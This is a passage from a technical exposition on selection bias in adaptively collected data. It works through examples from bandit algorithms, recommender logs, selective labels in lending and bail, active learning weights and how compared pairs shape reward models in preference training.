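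|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1 − p | 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 | 0.5 | p(1 − p) | 1/2 |
| Heads, heads | 1/4 | 1 | p² | 3/4 |

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and tosses it again only if the first toss is heads. The expected proportion of heads is ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375, below the coin's true rate of 0.5. After heads, the second toss tends to pull the average back towards one half, but after tails there is no second toss to raise it from 0.

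The tosses themselves are fair. A thousand repetitions produce about 1,500 tosses, of which about 750 are heads, so pooling them all gives one half. The bias comes from giving every repetition an equal say, because the repetitions that end after one toss are all tails. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a general formula:

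bias = −Cov(average, number of observations) / expected number of observations.

For the coin, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tosses is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125.

A Bayesian who records every toss needs no correction for the stopping rule. The decision to toss again depends only on the recorded first toss, so it drops out of the likelihood, as in the two-stage factorisation. The last column of the table starts from a prior that treats all values of p as equally plausible. If coins did vary this way, those that landed tails on the first toss would have an average p of 1/3, and the other two estimates would likewise match the average p of the coins that gave those results. The estimates can still be biased for an individual coin. With a fair coin, they average about 0.48 over many repetitions.

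Now suppose an assistant always makes the second toss but records it only if it is heads. The file still holds 1.5 tosses per repetition on average, but two thirds of them are heads, and pooling more repetitions does not correct this. Whether the second toss is recorded depends on its result, which is missing from the file whenever it is tails. Preferential sampling involves the same kind of dependence, and a Bayesian who ignores it will also get the wrong answer.

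### The direction of the bias in bandits

A multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice among several options, or arms, with unknown average rewards. Each round, the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that after a fixed number of rounds the expected average for each arm is at or below its true mean, provided that the selection rule meets two conditions:

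- If the rule would pick an arm with a given average so far, it would also pick that arm with a higher average, all else being equal.
- When the rule passes over an arm, that arm's past rewards do not affect which of the others it picks.

Many common algorithms meet both conditions, and the bias arises as it does with the coin.

In their smallest example, the learner tries two arms once each and gives a third try to the arm that did better, with ties going to arm 1. If both arms succeed half the time, each average is too low by 1/16. If both succeed 90 percent of the time, the bias is −0.0405 for arm 1 and −0.0045 for arm 2. Arm 1 is affected more because a failure on its first try usually costs it the third one, while arm 2 rarely gets a third try whatever happens. (These figures follow from the paper's formulas, though its text has the comparison backwards.)

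Shin and colleagues call that paper's title misleading for practitioners, because the result covers only a fixed arm at a fixed time. Stopping an experiment when the results look good pushes averages up. If someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin until the first heads, the proportion of heads in each run averages 0.69, not 0.5. Reporting whichever arm came out best also pushes the average up. Doing all of this at once can bias the average in either direction. Shin and colleagues prove that lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best arm, always has an upward bias in the average of the arm it reports. A company that runs an experiment until one advertisement is clearly ahead may therefore overstate that advertisement's click rate.

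In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) work out the size of the bias for upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which pick the arm whose average reward plus a bonus is highest. The bonus shrinks as the arm gets more tries. The bias matters most when several arms tie for best. In an example with three tied arms, a test of whether one arm's mean is below a stated value should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time, but gives one 6.8 percent of the time with 1,000 rounds and still 6.6 percent with 10,000. If one arm is clearly the best, the bias in its average is negligible. For inferior arms, the small number of tries is a bigger problem than the bias.

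More exploration reduces the bias but increases the regret, which is the reward lost by not always playing the best arm. For these algorithms, halving the bias relative to the standard error roughly quadruples the regret.

Some researchers look for conditions under which ordinary statistics remain valid. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses a condition called stability, which Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. It requires the number of times the algorithm picks each arm to stay close to a schedule that is the same in every repetition. The errors in each arm's average then follow a bell curve in long experiments. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (2026) weakens this requirement for an analyst who wants to estimate only one number. But stability does not make the bias disappear quickly. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms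 can be stable, yet in the example with tied arms, the false alarms barely fell after ten times as many rounds.

### Weighting by the probability of the action

If the algorithm picks arms partly at random and logs the probabilities, an analyst can remove the bias with importance weights. To estimate an arm's mean reward, the analyst divides each of its rewards by the probability the algorithm gave that arm in that round, then divides the sum by the total number of rounds. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, explain that this estimate is unbiased because the total number of rounds is fixed, whereas the number of times the algorithm picks a given arm is random.

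This correction does not work with the original coin rule, because the chance of a second toss after tails is zero. If that chance were one in ten, a second toss after tails would get a weight of 10, and the expected weighted average would be exactly 0.5. But one repetition in 40 would give tails and then heads, and the estimate would be (0 + 10)/2 = 5, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

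To control such extreme values, Hadad and colleagues predict the arm's reward from earlier rounds and use the weighted reward only to correct the error in that prediction. They also give less influence to rounds in which the arm had little chance of being picked. In one version, a round's influence is proportional to the square root of that chance. They prove that the errors in the resulting estimate follow a bell curve in long experiments if the probabilities are known and each probability at round t is at least a constant times t^(−α), for some α below 1.

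In their simulations with three arms, confidence intervals from this method contained the true value about as often as they should. Standard intervals around the ordinary average missed it far too often when the arms were equal or nearly equal. But the ordinary average often had the smaller mean squared error, especially when the arms differed a lot. Someone who needs only a single best guess, not a valid interval, may do better with the ordinary average despite its bias.

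Later work applies weighting to contextual bandits, in which the learner sees some facts about each case before acting. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) estimates how much better a learned policy performs than a fixed baseline, under a similar limit on how fast the probabilities can shrink. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that an unweighted analysis reflects the mix of cases in which the policy chose each action, rather than the mix in the population. If the model is misspecified, the two mixes can give different answers, just as the straight line through the lead readings depended on where the surveyor dug.

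### Recommenders and overlap

Engineers apply the same correction to recommender logs and call it inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity is the selection probability, which here is the chance that the system shows a given item to a given user.

Suppose a film service has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are horror fans. If it showed everyone a certain horror film, 50 percent of the fans and 5 percent of the other users would click, for an overall rate of 9.5 percent. Instead, the service shows the film to each fan with probability 0.9 and to each other user with probability 0.1. On average, 90 fans see it and click 45 times, and 90 other users see it and click 4.5 times, so the observed rate is 27.5 percent. Dividing each group's clicks by its probability of being shown the film corrects this bias, giving 45/0.9 + 4.5/0.1 = 95 clicks per 1,000 users, or 9.5 percent.

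If the service shows the film only to fans, the same formula gives 45/0.9 = 50 clicks per 1,000 users, or 5 percent, because it treats everyone else as if they would never click. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead gives 50 percent, because it treats everyone else as if they clicked at the same rate as fans. The analyst can't tell from the log which figure is closer to the truth. Without assumptions about the other 900 users, the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent.

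A tiny probability is almost as bad as zero. If each non-fan sees the film with probability 0.001, the service will show it to about one of them. If that person clicks, the click counts as 1,000 and pushes the estimated rate above 100 percent. Engineers can cap the weights, but capping brings back some of the bias.

Many ranking systems always show the items with the highest scores, and standard upper-confidence-bound algorithms also choose without randomness, so every selection probability is 0 or 1. Hadad and colleagues mention a workaround that estimates probabilities from how often the algorithm has picked each arm and sets a minimum value, but it does not guarantee valid confidence intervals. Reserving a small share of displays for random choices and logging their probabilities is safer. This must be done while the system is running, because later analysis cannot recover clicks on items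 that nobody saw.

### Selective labels

Often a person, rather than the algorithm, makes the decisions that produce the training data. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes bail records, which have data on returning to court only for defendants whom a judge released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty at a microlending company. When a loan officer and a model disagreed, repayment records showed who was right only if the officer had approved the loan.

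Loan officers may also respond to things that nobody writes down. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. In person, 500 of them make a good impression, and 90 percent of that group would repay a loan. Of the other 500, 50 percent would repay. If all 1,000 received loans, 70 percent would repay. The officers lend to 400 of the first group and 100 of the second, and 82 percent of these borrowers repay.

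Weighting cannot correct this figure because, based on the files alone, every applicant had the same 50 percent chance of a loan, so all the weights are equal. This is a true case of preferential sampling, because the choice of borrowers depends on their ability to repay even after the analyst accounts for everything on file. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the general problem using recorded features X and unrecorded features U, both of which can affect the decision and be related to the true outcome. Here, U is the officers' private impressions, which play the same role as the sickly plants in the soil survey.

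Overlap can fail at the same time. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if experts consistently refuse a certain kind of case, no such case gets a label. The more the experts agree, the larger this gap in the labels may be.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness. If selection depends only on recorded attributes and overlap holds, they use inverse weighting to get exact answers. Without restrictions on selection, they derive the range of answers consistent with the data. In the loan example, 410 borrowers repaid and 500 applicants received no loan, so the repayment rate for all 1,000 could be from 41 to 91 percent.

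D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for a trial that randomly assigns cases to people who decide with or without AI advice. The trial data identify exactly the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of applicants who would default if given a loan, so that unknown share cancels in the comparison. The AI's accuracy when deciding alone can still only be bounded above and below, though combining data from both groups tightens the bounds.

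*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how much useful private information human decision-makers have. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override a risk algorithm. Cases reached the judges almost at random, so stricter and more lenient judges saw similar defendants. The study measures how misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime, varied with judges' release rates, and extrapolates from this to the defendants whom judges had detained.

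They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked. The labels from those skilled judges are the clearest cases of preferential sampling, because their private information predicted the outcome. Purely random overrides would not cause this bias, but labels from poor decision-makers can still be biased, because overrides that are worse than random also depend on risk, only in the wrong direction.

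### When the system changes the population

All these corrections assume that the target population does not change while the system learns about it. Hadad and colleagues assume that every round draws a new person from the same distribution. The framework D'Amour describes assumes that decisions about other people do not affect a person's outcome. A system with enough influence can violate both assumptions.

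A predictive policing algorithm could alter its own future training data. Police send patrols to the places where the algorithm predicts the most crime, and the patrols may deter some of it. If engineers then retrain the algorithm on later crime records, those records will reflect any deterrent effect of the patrols.

Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month. The algorithm sends patrols to the first, where burglaries fall to 93, and the police record every burglary in both. Every selection probability is 1, so importance weights leave the data unchanged. Yet the retrained algorithm ranks the second district as more dangerous. The figure of 93 applies to the first district only while it has patrols. If the police move their patrols to the second district, burglaries in the first may climb back to 100.

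Drug offences raise a different problem. Police often discover them by looking, so extra patrols can produce more records even if the number of offences stays the same. An analyst who knew the chance of detection in each district could in principle correct this selection effect. For the burglaries, the analyst needs to know how patrols affect crime, which requires an experiment that varies the patrols. Even random patrols may not be enough. If a month of patrols keeps burglary down for several months afterwards, the analyst cannot use later months without patrols to learn how much burglary the district would have had if it had never been patrolled.

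## Active learning: labels requested where the model is unsure

An active learner starts with many unlabelled cases and requests labels only for the ones it selects. Engineers use active learning when labels are expensive, for example when each one takes a doctor's time.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose every case has a score between 0 and 1, and its label is "yes" above some unknown cut point and "no" below it. A learner that always requests the label at the middle of the remaining interval halves that interval each time, so 10 labels locate the cut point to within a thousandth. Random sampling would need about a thousand labels for the same precision. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states the general rule that, when labels contain no errors, random sampling needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε, while the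 halving strategy needs a number proportional to log(1/ε).

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Uncertainty sampling is one of the earliest and simplest rules. The learner requests the label of the case closest to its decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one label to the other. However, a model can also be unsure because the labels are noisy, and more noisy labels teach it little.

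Disagreement rules are meant to avoid this waste by comparing several models that all fit the labels so far. Suppose two models are equally plausible. If both give a case a 50 percent chance of "yes", its label does not help choose between them. If one gives it 95 percent and the other 5 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but the label will be strong evidence for one model over the other. A common disagreement rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), scores each case by how much its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

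Uncertainty sampling can also get stuck on a classifier that isn't the best available. Suppose a classifier divides a road at a single cut point, calling every site before the cut clean and every site after it contaminated. The first 30 percent of the sites are actually contaminated, the next 20 percent are clean and the last 50 percent are contaminated. If the first few labels come from around the middle of the road, the learner puts the cut at the halfway point. It then requests labels only near that cut, and they all agree with it. The learner never requests labels from the contaminated sites at the start of the road, so it gets 30 percent of the sites wrong, while a cut at the very start would get only 20 percent wrong. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) call this the missed cluster problem, a name they take from Dasgupta and Hsu (2008).

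### Why the training loss is biased

Training normally minimises the average loss over the labelled cases, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. If the cases are a random sample, this average is an unbiased estimate of any fixed model's loss on the target population. Active learners favour hard cases, which usually makes the average too high.

In a pool of four cases, a fixed model has a loss of 6 on case A and 2 on each of the others, so the true average loss is 3. A learner picks two different cases, one after the other, each time with probability proportional to loss. A real learner would have to guess the losses. Case A is among the picks 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random pair, so the expected average loss on the two picks is 3.6.

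An excess of 0.6 would not affect training if it were the same for every model. It differs between models because the plain average gives extra weight to mistakes on the kinds of cases the learner oversamples, so the model with the lowest training loss may not have the lowest loss on the target population. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) examined the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that refer to a 2017 study by Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, which applied active learning to neural networks for images. Two of the 15 mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

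### Correct and misspecified models

David MacKay noted the bias in 1992 but dismissed it for Bayesian analyses, on the principle that the likelihood contains all the evidence the data provide about the parameters. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the principle is controversial and that MacKay's argument assumes the model is correct.

An active learner can easily meet the other three premises for ignorable selection. A program picks each case using stored labels and random numbers, and engineers can start with a random batch and keep every label. Active learning is then an adaptive design, and the choice of cases does not bias a Bayesian analysis with a correct model. The road classifier fails because its model is incorrect, since no cut point matches the road. Active learning could still become preferential sampling if annotators skipped cases they found difficult and nobody recorded why.

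Choosing cases without using their labels can still make a misspecified model less accurate. Suppose the truth is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. Measurements at the two ends of the interval are the most informative for fitting a line, and exact ones give y = x. The best line for the whole interval is y = x − 1/6. The line through the ends has a mean squared error of 1/30, six times the best line's 1/180.

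*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in simulations of Bayesian adaptive design, which picks each measurement to maximise the expected information gain about the model's parameters. The study simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 measurements each, in which the true relationship was quadratic with added noise. With a quadratic or cubic model, adaptive design reached the best possible predictions faster than random sampling. With a straight-line model, its final predictions were worse than those from random sampling. In these regression models the readings do not affect which locations are chosen, so the harm came from the wrong model and the uneven locations, without any preferential sampling.

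The bias grew as the best straight line fitted the truth less well. It disappeared when the model assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100. Sloman and colleagues repeated this test with the original measurement locations and got almost the same improvement, so the improvement did not come from better locations. They scored predictions by the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a mistake more when the stated uncertainty is small. Assuming more noise therefore reduces the penalty for the same wrong line, so this remedy may improve the stated uncertainty more than the line itself.

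They also simulated a preference task with 200 gambles, each offering some chance of winning one amount and otherwise losing another. Simulated participants accepted or refused each gamble, and the fitted model was expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the participants followed that theory, the model learned faster with adaptively selected gambles than with random ones and ended up equally accurate. In another version, the participants followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better and allows people to distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Selecting gambles adaptively then led to systematically worse predictions across the 200 gambles than selecting them at random. Because the participants were simulated, these results show that the bias can arise in preference learning but not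 how large it is with real people.

### Importance weights for a stream of cases

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, developed a correction for cases that arrive one at a time. For each new case, the learner does the following:

1. It calculates a probability p of requesting the label, using the case and everything recorded so far.
2. It requests the label with that probability.
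3. If it gets the label, it stores the case with an importance weight of 1/p.
4. It refits the classifier by minimising the weighted loss.

To estimate a classifier's average loss, the learner weights each labelled case's loss by the inverse of the probability that it requested the label, adds up the weighted losses, and divides by the number of cases that arrived, including the unlabelled ones. Engineers apply the same inverse weighting to recommender logs. If 1,000 cases arrive and the learner requests labels for all 100 hard ones and for each of the 900 easy ones with probability 0.1, it needs about 190 labels.

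Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if the probability of requesting a label never falls below a fixed minimum p, the learner converges to the best classifier in its class, even when no classifier in the class is perfect. Several earlier active learners lacked this guarantee. However, the method adds variance, and in the worst case the learner may need 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as many when p is 0.1.

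The rule they recommend for setting p reduces this problem. The learner keeps every classifier whose weighted loss is close to the lowest so far. Losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p is the largest difference in loss that any two of these classifiers could have on the new case. On the road, the cut at the start and the cut at the halfway point disagree about every site in the first half, so the learner requests every label there until the weighted losses rule out the worse cut.

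If all the remaining classifiers would have the same loss on a case, p is zero and overlap fails. This does not affect the choice between classifiers, because the case adds nothing to the difference between their losses. But the weighted loss of any one classifier is no longer an unbiased estimate of its true loss. Whether a case needs overlap therefore depends on the estimand.

Active learning saves fewer labels when even the best classifier makes many mistakes. The number of labels needed includes a term proportional to that classifier's loss times the number of cases, and Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that no active learner can avoid this term.

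*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) presents a later version of the method that does not need to keep a set of candidate classifiers. Its weights also give unbiased loss estimates for models of a different kind from the one that chose the data, which would be useful because labelled data often stay in use after that model is replaced. But Van Tulder and Loog argue that unbiased estimates do not guarantee a good result for the next model. The weights restore the proportions of each region but cannot supply detail where the learner took few samples, and a single rare case with a large weight can distort the fit. In one of their artificial data sets, with a ring of outliers around two clusters, a quadratic classifier consistently did worse with the weighted active sample than with a random one. They had to tune the data carefully to produce this effect, and it did not occur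 with linear classifiers.

### Levelled weights for a fixed pool

Most applications of active learning use a fixed pool of unlabelled cases. The learner does not request a label for the same case twice, so the selection probabilities change after every pick, and weighting each case by one over its selection probability no longer gives an unbiased estimate. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights that give an unbiased estimate in this setting.

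Let N be the number of cases in the pool and M the number of labels the learner will request. At pick m, the learner chooses a case with probability q and observes its loss L_m. Dividing this loss by Nq gives, on average, the total loss of all the unlabelled cases divided by N, because each case's probability cancels. The losses of the labelled cases are already known. Adding their total, also divided by N, completes the pool average:

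a_m = L_m/(Nq) + (L_1 + … + L_(m−1))/N.

Each a_m is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool, and so is the simple average of the M estimates. But that average gives too much weight to early picks, because each loss appears again in every later estimate. With a pool of four and two purely random picks, the first loss gets a weight of 1.25 and the second 0.75.

To level the weights, Farquhar and colleagues multiply each a_m by a constant c_m before averaging. The total weight on the loss from pick m is then

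v_m = c_m/(Nq) + (c_(m+1) + … + c_M)/N.

The expected value of 1/q is the number of cases still unlabelled, N − m + 1. Requiring every v_m to have an expected value of 1 gives M equations, which can be solved backwards from the last pick:

c_m = N(N − M) / ((N − m)(N − m + 1)).

These constants add up to M, so the estimate remains unbiased. (One line of the paper's appendix mistakenly says that the weights v_m always add up to M, which is true only on average.) Substituting c_m into the formula for v_m gives the levelled weight:

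v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If every unlabelled case is equally likely, or if the learner eventually labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1.

In the example with four cases and two picks, the weight for the first pick is 1 + 2/3 × (1/(4q) − 1). Case A has q = 1/2 and a weight of 2/3, while the other three each have q = 1/6 and a weight of 4/3. The expected weight is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 4/3 = 1. For the second pick, the weight simplifies to 1/(3q).

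| Order of picks | Chance | Plain average loss | Weights | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then another case | 50% | 4 | 2/3 and 1 | 3 |
| Another case, then A | 30% | 4 | 4/3 and 5/9 | 3 |
| Two cases other than A | 20% | 2 | 4/3 and 5/3 | 3 |

The weighted average is exactly right every time because the selection probabilities are proportional to the losses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds for any pool with non-negative losses. In practice the losses are unknown until the labels are seen, so they have to be guessed, and the weighted estimate can be less or more variable than the plain average depending on how good the guesses are.

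The overlap condition requires every unlabelled case to have some chance of selection at every step. If the learner could never pick case D, that case's loss would be missing from the total, and the weighted estimate would average 10/4 = 2.5 instead of 3. Many active learners violate this condition because they always pick the highest-scoring case. Engineers can fix this by making a small share of the picks uniformly at random, or by turning the scores into selection probabilities.

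Choosing a small share of cases at random satisfies the condition but produces very uneven weights. With a pool of 1,000 cases, a budget of 100 labels and a 10 percent chance of a random pick, the highest-scoring case gets a weight of about 0.1 at the first step and any other case gets about 9.1. The corrected estimate therefore depends mostly on the few labels that came from random picks. Spreading the selection probability more gradually over the high-scoring cases makes the weights more even.

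The weights also restore only the proportions of the pool. If the pool does not represent the target population, they cannot correct the difference.

### Effects on training

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the weights on linear regression, using data that no straight line could fit. The pool had 101 points, with 5 in a small, distant cluster and 96 in two larger ones. The learner favoured points far from its earlier picks, so it oversampled the small cluster, and the unweighted line fitted the other points poorly. Over 1,000 runs, training with the weights reduced the loss on new data, and the weighted line came close to the best possible line even with few labels.

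They then trained a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its parameters (about 80,000 here), to recognise handwritten digits. To imitate difficult real data, they gave 10 percent of the images random labels and made zeros 100 times as common as nines. When used to estimate the loss of an already trained network, the weights removed the bias and slightly reduced the variance. But networks trained with the weights had slightly higher loss and lower accuracy on new images than networks trained without them. With other image data, balanced classes or a different kind of Bayesian network, the weights made the results slightly worse or left them about the same.

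Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new cases. Active learning makes the training loss too high, so the two errors can partly cancel. In their measurements, the overfitting error was small for linear regression, about the same size as the active learning bias for the handwritten digits, and larger than that bias for a set of clothing images. Removing the active learning bias from a network could therefore leave the overfitting error with nothing to offset it.

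Later the same year, Murray, Allingham and colleagues tested this explanation in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021), using networks that favour simple functions when data are scarce and so overfit less. If overfitting was the reason the weights had failed to help, they should have helped these networks. In experiments on nine regression data sets, with each run repeated 40 times, the weights again removed the bias in the estimated loss but did not improve predictions on new data.

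Murray and colleagues suggest that the extra variance from the weights offset the benefit of removing the bias. They also dispute that the two errors cancel, arguing that overfitting is a form of variance, which always adds to the total error. Their experiment does not show which explanation is right. The original explanation predicts an improvement only if the active learning bias was larger than the overfitting, and the paper is inconsistent about whether this was true in these networks.

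Model flexibility may explain much of the difference without any cancellation. A straight line usually can't fit every case exactly, so its position depends on how much weight each case gets. If a network can fit almost every labelled case, changing the weights on those cases may make little difference to its predictions.

### Effects on evaluation

Overfitting is not a concern when engineers are only measuring a finished model's loss on new cases. Farquhar and colleagues recommended the levelled weights for this purpose, and later work supports the recommendation.

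Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used the weights to evaluate versions of Llama 2 on text classification with up to 400 labels. A second language model predicted which cases were likely to have high losses, and the learner picked those more often. The error in the estimated loss was 32 percent lower on average than with random picks. A second model with 7 billion parameters worked well even when the model under evaluation had 70 billion. The method did poorly for one combination of model and data set, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to a large number of wrong labels in the data.

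*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the variance further by using a model that takes little compute to predict the label, and therefore the loss, of every case in the pool. The method subtracts from each real loss a multiple of the difference between that case's predicted loss and the average predicted loss. These differences add up to zero over the pool, so subtracting them does not change the average being estimated. With the best multiple and the same selection rule, a correlation of 0.8 between the original estimate and the correction would reduce the variance to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, of its earlier value. The method also provides confidence intervals that are valid when the number of labels is large, and it includes a small share of uniformly random picks to maintain overlap.

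### Designs that allow for a wrong model

An active learner can also take misspecification into account when it chooses cases. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

- the error of the best model in the class, which no amount of data can remove
- the squared difference between the learned model and that best model
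- an interaction between the two, which can be positive or negative.

Suppose the true value at some point is 10 and the best model in the class predicts 8. A learned model that predicts 7 has a squared error of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. A learned model that predicts 9 is just as far from the best model, but its squared error is only 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, because its deviation from the best model partly cancels the best model's own error. Tang and colleagues call this de-amplification.

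Their selection rule multiplies the expected information gain by two factors. The first favours cases that make the sample more like the target population, and the second favours cases where the current model disagrees with another model that stands in for the unknown best one. They tested the rule on fitting a line to a quadratic curve, locating the source of a signal, and choosing when to take blood samples after a dose of a drug. In all three, it had lower error than random selection, information gain alone, and information gain combined with only the first factor.

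In the signal and drug experiments, the rule that performed best also produced the sample least like the target population, so a representative sample is not always best for a misspecified model. The improvement for the straight line must have come from getting closer to the best line rather than from cancellation, because the interaction is zero when the best line minimises squared error over the target population.

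Tang and colleagues base their rule on an upper bound on the error and do not know how close that bound is to the actual error. The rule also has settings that someone must tune, and changing one of them affects all three goals. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses the same problem more cautiously by choosing the experiment that performs best under the worst case it allows for. Sloman and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of including more exploratory trials alongside those the model predicts will be most informative.

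## Preference training: how the compared pairs shape the fitted reward

In preference training the model writes the cases itself, whereas an active learner picks from cases that already exist. Users, staff and filtering programs then make further choices before a comparison reaches the reward model. Some of these choices are ignorable and others are preferential. Even the ignorable ones can change the fitted scores, because the Bradley-Terry model often doesn't match how people choose.

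### Five choices between prompt and training set

As in the soil survey, the choice of which pairs to compare is ignorable if it depends only on data included in the analysis and on pure chance, and preferential if it still depends on what people prefer after the analyst accounts for all the recorded data.

| Choice | Ignorable when | Preferential when |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts arrive | Engineers draw them from a stored list | Users write them, and their unrecorded aims also affect their judgements |
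| Which responses exist | The policy writes them, using stored scores and a stored reference model | Staff rewrite or drop some by judgement and keep no record |
| Which pairs go to people | A program picks them by stored scores | Staff pick pairs that look instructive |
| Who gives a rating | Everyone who is asked answers | Users decide whether to rate |
| Which labels survive | The filter uses only facts stored before labelling | The filter looks at the labels, and the analysis lacks those it rejected |

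*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) observes that developers often collect preference data from whatever users happen to type. Suppose experienced programmers ask most of the coding questions and like short answers, while beginners ask most of the cooking questions and like long ones. A reward model may learn that short answers suit code, and then give low scores to the long explanations that beginning programmers need. If the data included each user's experience, the model could treat it as an ordinary covariate. The paper suggests asking users for their reasons or inferring their aims from past behaviour, and argues for deliberately varying the hidden factors. Its experiments assume that the aims are known, so they do not show how well inferred aims would work.

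Programs that select pairs usually leave a better record of how they chose than users do. The method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) selects cases where the policy is uncertain, then filters them by the gap between the two responses' scores. Both the uncertainty and the gap are recorded, so the choice is ignorable. The choice of pairs is also ignorable when people rank a whole set of responses and engineers convert the ranking into pairs, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as common practice. But a ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so one prompt can count six times as much as another just because the model wrote more answers to it.

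Volunteered ratings are a much clearer case of preferential sampling. Suppose 1,000 users see an answer and 700 like it. If 5 percent of the satisfied users and 20 percent of the others press a rating button, the data will contain 35 approvals and 60 disapprovals, an approval rate of 37 percent. Treating silence as dislike would be even worse, lowering the rate to 3.5 percent. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns against this because developers treat actions such as copying an answer as signs of approval, and a user may be happy with an answer without copying it.

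If satisfied users pressed the button at one fixed rate for every answer, and dissatisfied users at another, the approval rates would be distorted but would still rank the answers correctly. However, the same paper notes that some responses are more likely than others to draw feedback. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where users compare answers from two models, reports that the site cannot fully observe how users decide to vote. It also lists style and speed as influences on the votes. Because style and speed distort the votes themselves, sampling voters at random would not remove their effect.

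Filtering labels after they are collected can do similar damage. Suppose people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, and the current reward model also favours A. If a cleaning program deletes half of the labels that contradict the model, then out of 100 labels, 60 for A and 20 for B remain, and the apparent preference for A rises to 75 percent.

Keeping only unanimous labels widens the gaps between reward scores without changing the order of the responses. Suppose three people independently judge each pair, and each prefers A to B with probability 0.6. All three choose A with probability 0.216 and all three choose B with probability 0.064, so A wins 77 percent of the comparisons that are kept. The odds in favor of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5³. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so this rule triples every gap. A policy trained on the inflated scores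 moves as far from the starting policy as it would with accurate scores and a third of the intended penalty on moving away.

Someone who receives the data set may have no way to detect bias from how the pairs were chosen. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that such data typically consist of the prompts, the candidate responses and a label for each pair. The people who collected the comparisons may be able to ignore their own selection rule when an outside analyst cannot. Sugden and Smith described the same situation for surveys.

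### The policy as a sampling density

The best policy for the penalised objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, π_ref is the reference model, r̂ is the fitted reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add to one. In the shared latent process model, the density of measuring sites at location x is exp(α + βS(x)), where S is the hidden surface. The comparison below is an inference from the two formulas, not a finding of the works that introduced them.

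In both formulas, the density of samples rises exponentially, with the height of the surface in the spatial model and with the reward in the policy. A larger β strengthens the preference in the spatial model but keeps the policy closer to its reference probabilities. With β at 0.5, the policy multiplies a response's reference probability by about 7.4 for each point of reward, the same factor that a spatial β of 2 gave for each unit of the surface. Once the number of sites is fixed, a Poisson process places them as independent draws from a density proportional to the intensity, and a policy likewise produces its responses to a prompt as independent draws.

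The two differ in what is inside the exponential. One has S, the true surface, which the analyst never sees, and the other has the fitted reward r̂, which is calculated from recorded labels. The next batch of responses therefore depends on human taste only through those labels. In the notation of the two-stage factorisation, [X1 | S, X0, Y0] equals [X1 | X0, Y0], so the selection term drops out of the likelihood. A policy may concentrate on well-liked answers, much as a surveyor may head for contaminated ground, but it does so using labels that the analyst also has.

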